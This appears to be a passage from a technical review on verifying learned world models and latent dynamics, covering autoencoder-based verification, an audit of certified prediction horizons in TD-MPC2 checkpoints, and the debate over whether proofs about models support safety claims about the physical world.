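If many physical states share one hidden state, the hidden state has many possible successors. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) account for this with a latent map that sends a hidden state to the set of all its possible successors. They learn this map from data with Gaussian process regression, which also bounds its own error under certain assumptions. They then build a graph of cells, as for a Morse graph, in which a cell passes only if every path from it reaches the goal without touching an unsafe cell. All physical states that the encoder sends to a passing cell then also reach the goal safely.

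The encoding must also preserve the set of unsafe states. Reed and colleagues use an encoder whose outputs are convex functions of its input, and they enlarge the encoded unsafe regions so that, with at least 99.99% confidence, the regions contain every unsafe state. They criticize the transfer theory of Lutkus and colleagues for having no sound way to define the latent domain.

Their largest test is a robot that steers by 24 range readings. The full system has 26 variables, which they compressed to two. They verified about 48% of the latent space, and building the graph took about 100 minutes. The compression is less drastic than it sounds, because with fixed obstacles the robot's position in the plane determines all 24 readings. A smaller example is more telling, because they compressed a genuinely three-dimensional system to two dimensions and still verified almost all of the latent space.

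The proof requires a bound on how irregular the unknown dynamics are and assumes that the learned regression model represents them accurately, but the data can't confirm either assumption. The convex encoder also limits what the hidden state can represent, as noted in the paper.

### Testing certificates on learned world models

Learned world models rarely come with such a bound. Wang audited TD-MPC2, a family of public models that control simulated robots by planning in a learned latent space. Wang used the model alone to certify how many steps it can predict before its error exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The certified horizon is $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\lambda$ steps, where $\lambda$ is the measured rate at which nearby latent trajectories separate. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.27$, this is about six steps. Wang then ran the real simulator to see how long the predictions stayed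 within the tolerance.

The audit covered 84 checkpoints, which are saved copies of trained models.

| Result for the model's closed loop | Checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Trajectories separate, and the certified horizon is within a factor of 1.5 of the measured one | 11 |
| Trajectories separate, but the certified horizon is further off | 31 |
| No reliable separation, and predictions mostly stay accurate | 13 |
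| No reliable separation, but predictions drift off because of bias | 29 |

Where trajectories separate, the certified horizon was usually too long. The measured horizon was typically half the certified one when separation was fast and a third when it was slower. The formula includes only error growth, so it omits the model's first-step error. In 25 of the 42 checkpoints with separating trajectories, predictions failed within three steps because the one-step error was already close to the tolerance. In the 15 with longer horizons, the typical ratio of measured to certified horizon was 0.94. Wang chose this split after seeing the results, and the individual ratios are noisy. For three checkpoints with ratios near 1, measuring other episodes gave ratios from 0.16 to 1.10.

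The models in the last row of the table matter most for certified basins. Their latent trajectories don't reliably separate, so a Lyapunov certificate would look most promising for them, but they still mispredicted the simulator. Even in a contracting model, one-step errors add up, to as much as ten times the size of a single error if distances shrink by 10% per step. Together with the 25 checkpoints that failed within three steps, these models bring the number of checkpoints where one-step error decided the outcome to 54 of 84. Larger models didn't solve the problem. Seven checkpoints with 1 to 317 million parameters, tested on five tasks each, never matched the certificate's accuracy on its best task among the smaller single-task models.

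A certificate can also be attached to the wrong quantity. In Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, the systems are frictionless, like an ideal pendulum, so they conserve energy and have no attractors. A learned model can conserve a quantity of its own perfectly while the true energy of its predictions drifts. Wang therefore decodes the hidden state into position and velocity and computes the physical energy from those. After $n$ steps the error in energy is at most

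$$\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_{\text{readout}} + n\,\delta,$$

where the terms come from the initial encoding, the decoder and the drift per step. With pendulum images as input, a model trained to keep a learned quantity constant gave a useful horizon in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 for an unconstrained model. This excluded up to 2.3% of states, where the decoder was unstable. The same lesson applies to Lyapunov functions. A decreasing $V$ on hidden states is a fact about the world only if someone has connected its levels to physical quantities.

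Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, studied a simulated car whose world model was trained on 1,500 ordinary trajectories. They then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. A safety estimate learned inside the world model was too confident there, and the car hit obstacles. Disagreement among predictors trained on the same data is a common warning sign, but it stayed low everywhere in this test because the predictors were all wrong in the same way.

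Their remedy compares each predicted hidden state with the one inferred from the next camera image. When recent errors are larger, the method treats a larger set of hidden states as possible, and the car acts on the worst safety value in that set. This led to significantly fewer failures than earlier methods, both in simulation and on hardware. The theorem bounds how often the error exceeds the estimated range, not how often the car crashes. It also assumes that the new trajectory is statistically like those used for calibration, and a new slippery region would violate that assumption.

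### The dispute over proofs about models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a framework for AI safety that combines a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so in this framework the model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what can happen. It needn't describe everything else. A certified region with an error margin is a small instance of this scheme, because the model allows every next state within $e$ of the predicted state $f(x)$ and the proof covers all of them.

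The advantage of this approach is that the proof covers every state in the region, and only the error bound still has to be justified. Testing alone gives no comparable list of what could still go wrong. The argument is about as strong as a safety argument can be when the physics is known and the disturbances have known limits, as with the two cars.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that individual cases can contain more information than a given sound formal system can handle, however much computing power is available. Like the undecidability theorem for saturated networks, this limit rules out a single verifier for all cases, but it doesn't affect a certificate that someone has already checked for a particular network.

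The objection from model error is much stronger. For world models learned from images, nobody has an error bound that holds at every state, and in the 2026 tests the error was often large enough to decide the outcome by itself. A proof about such a model supports a safety claim about the world only if the model's error is small enough, and the evidence for that is currently weak.

Defenders of proofs can answer that the condition can be monitored while the machine runs. In the neuron example, the model predicts that any state within 0.5 of the attractor will move to within 0.234 of it, so an unexpected error of up to 0.666 still leaves the machine within 0.9. A monitor that compares each prediction with the observed state would then detect the error. It could switch to a backup controller, provided that someone has shown the backup to be safe on the real machine from every state within 0.9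 of the attractor.

This answer works only for errors that appear in the hidden state. In the cart-and-pole example, the model error is zero at every step while the cart runs off the track, so the monitor would never trigger. Ruling out such failures requires a separate argument that the hidden state determines everything the safety specification depends on, and that argument is still missing for networks trained on images.
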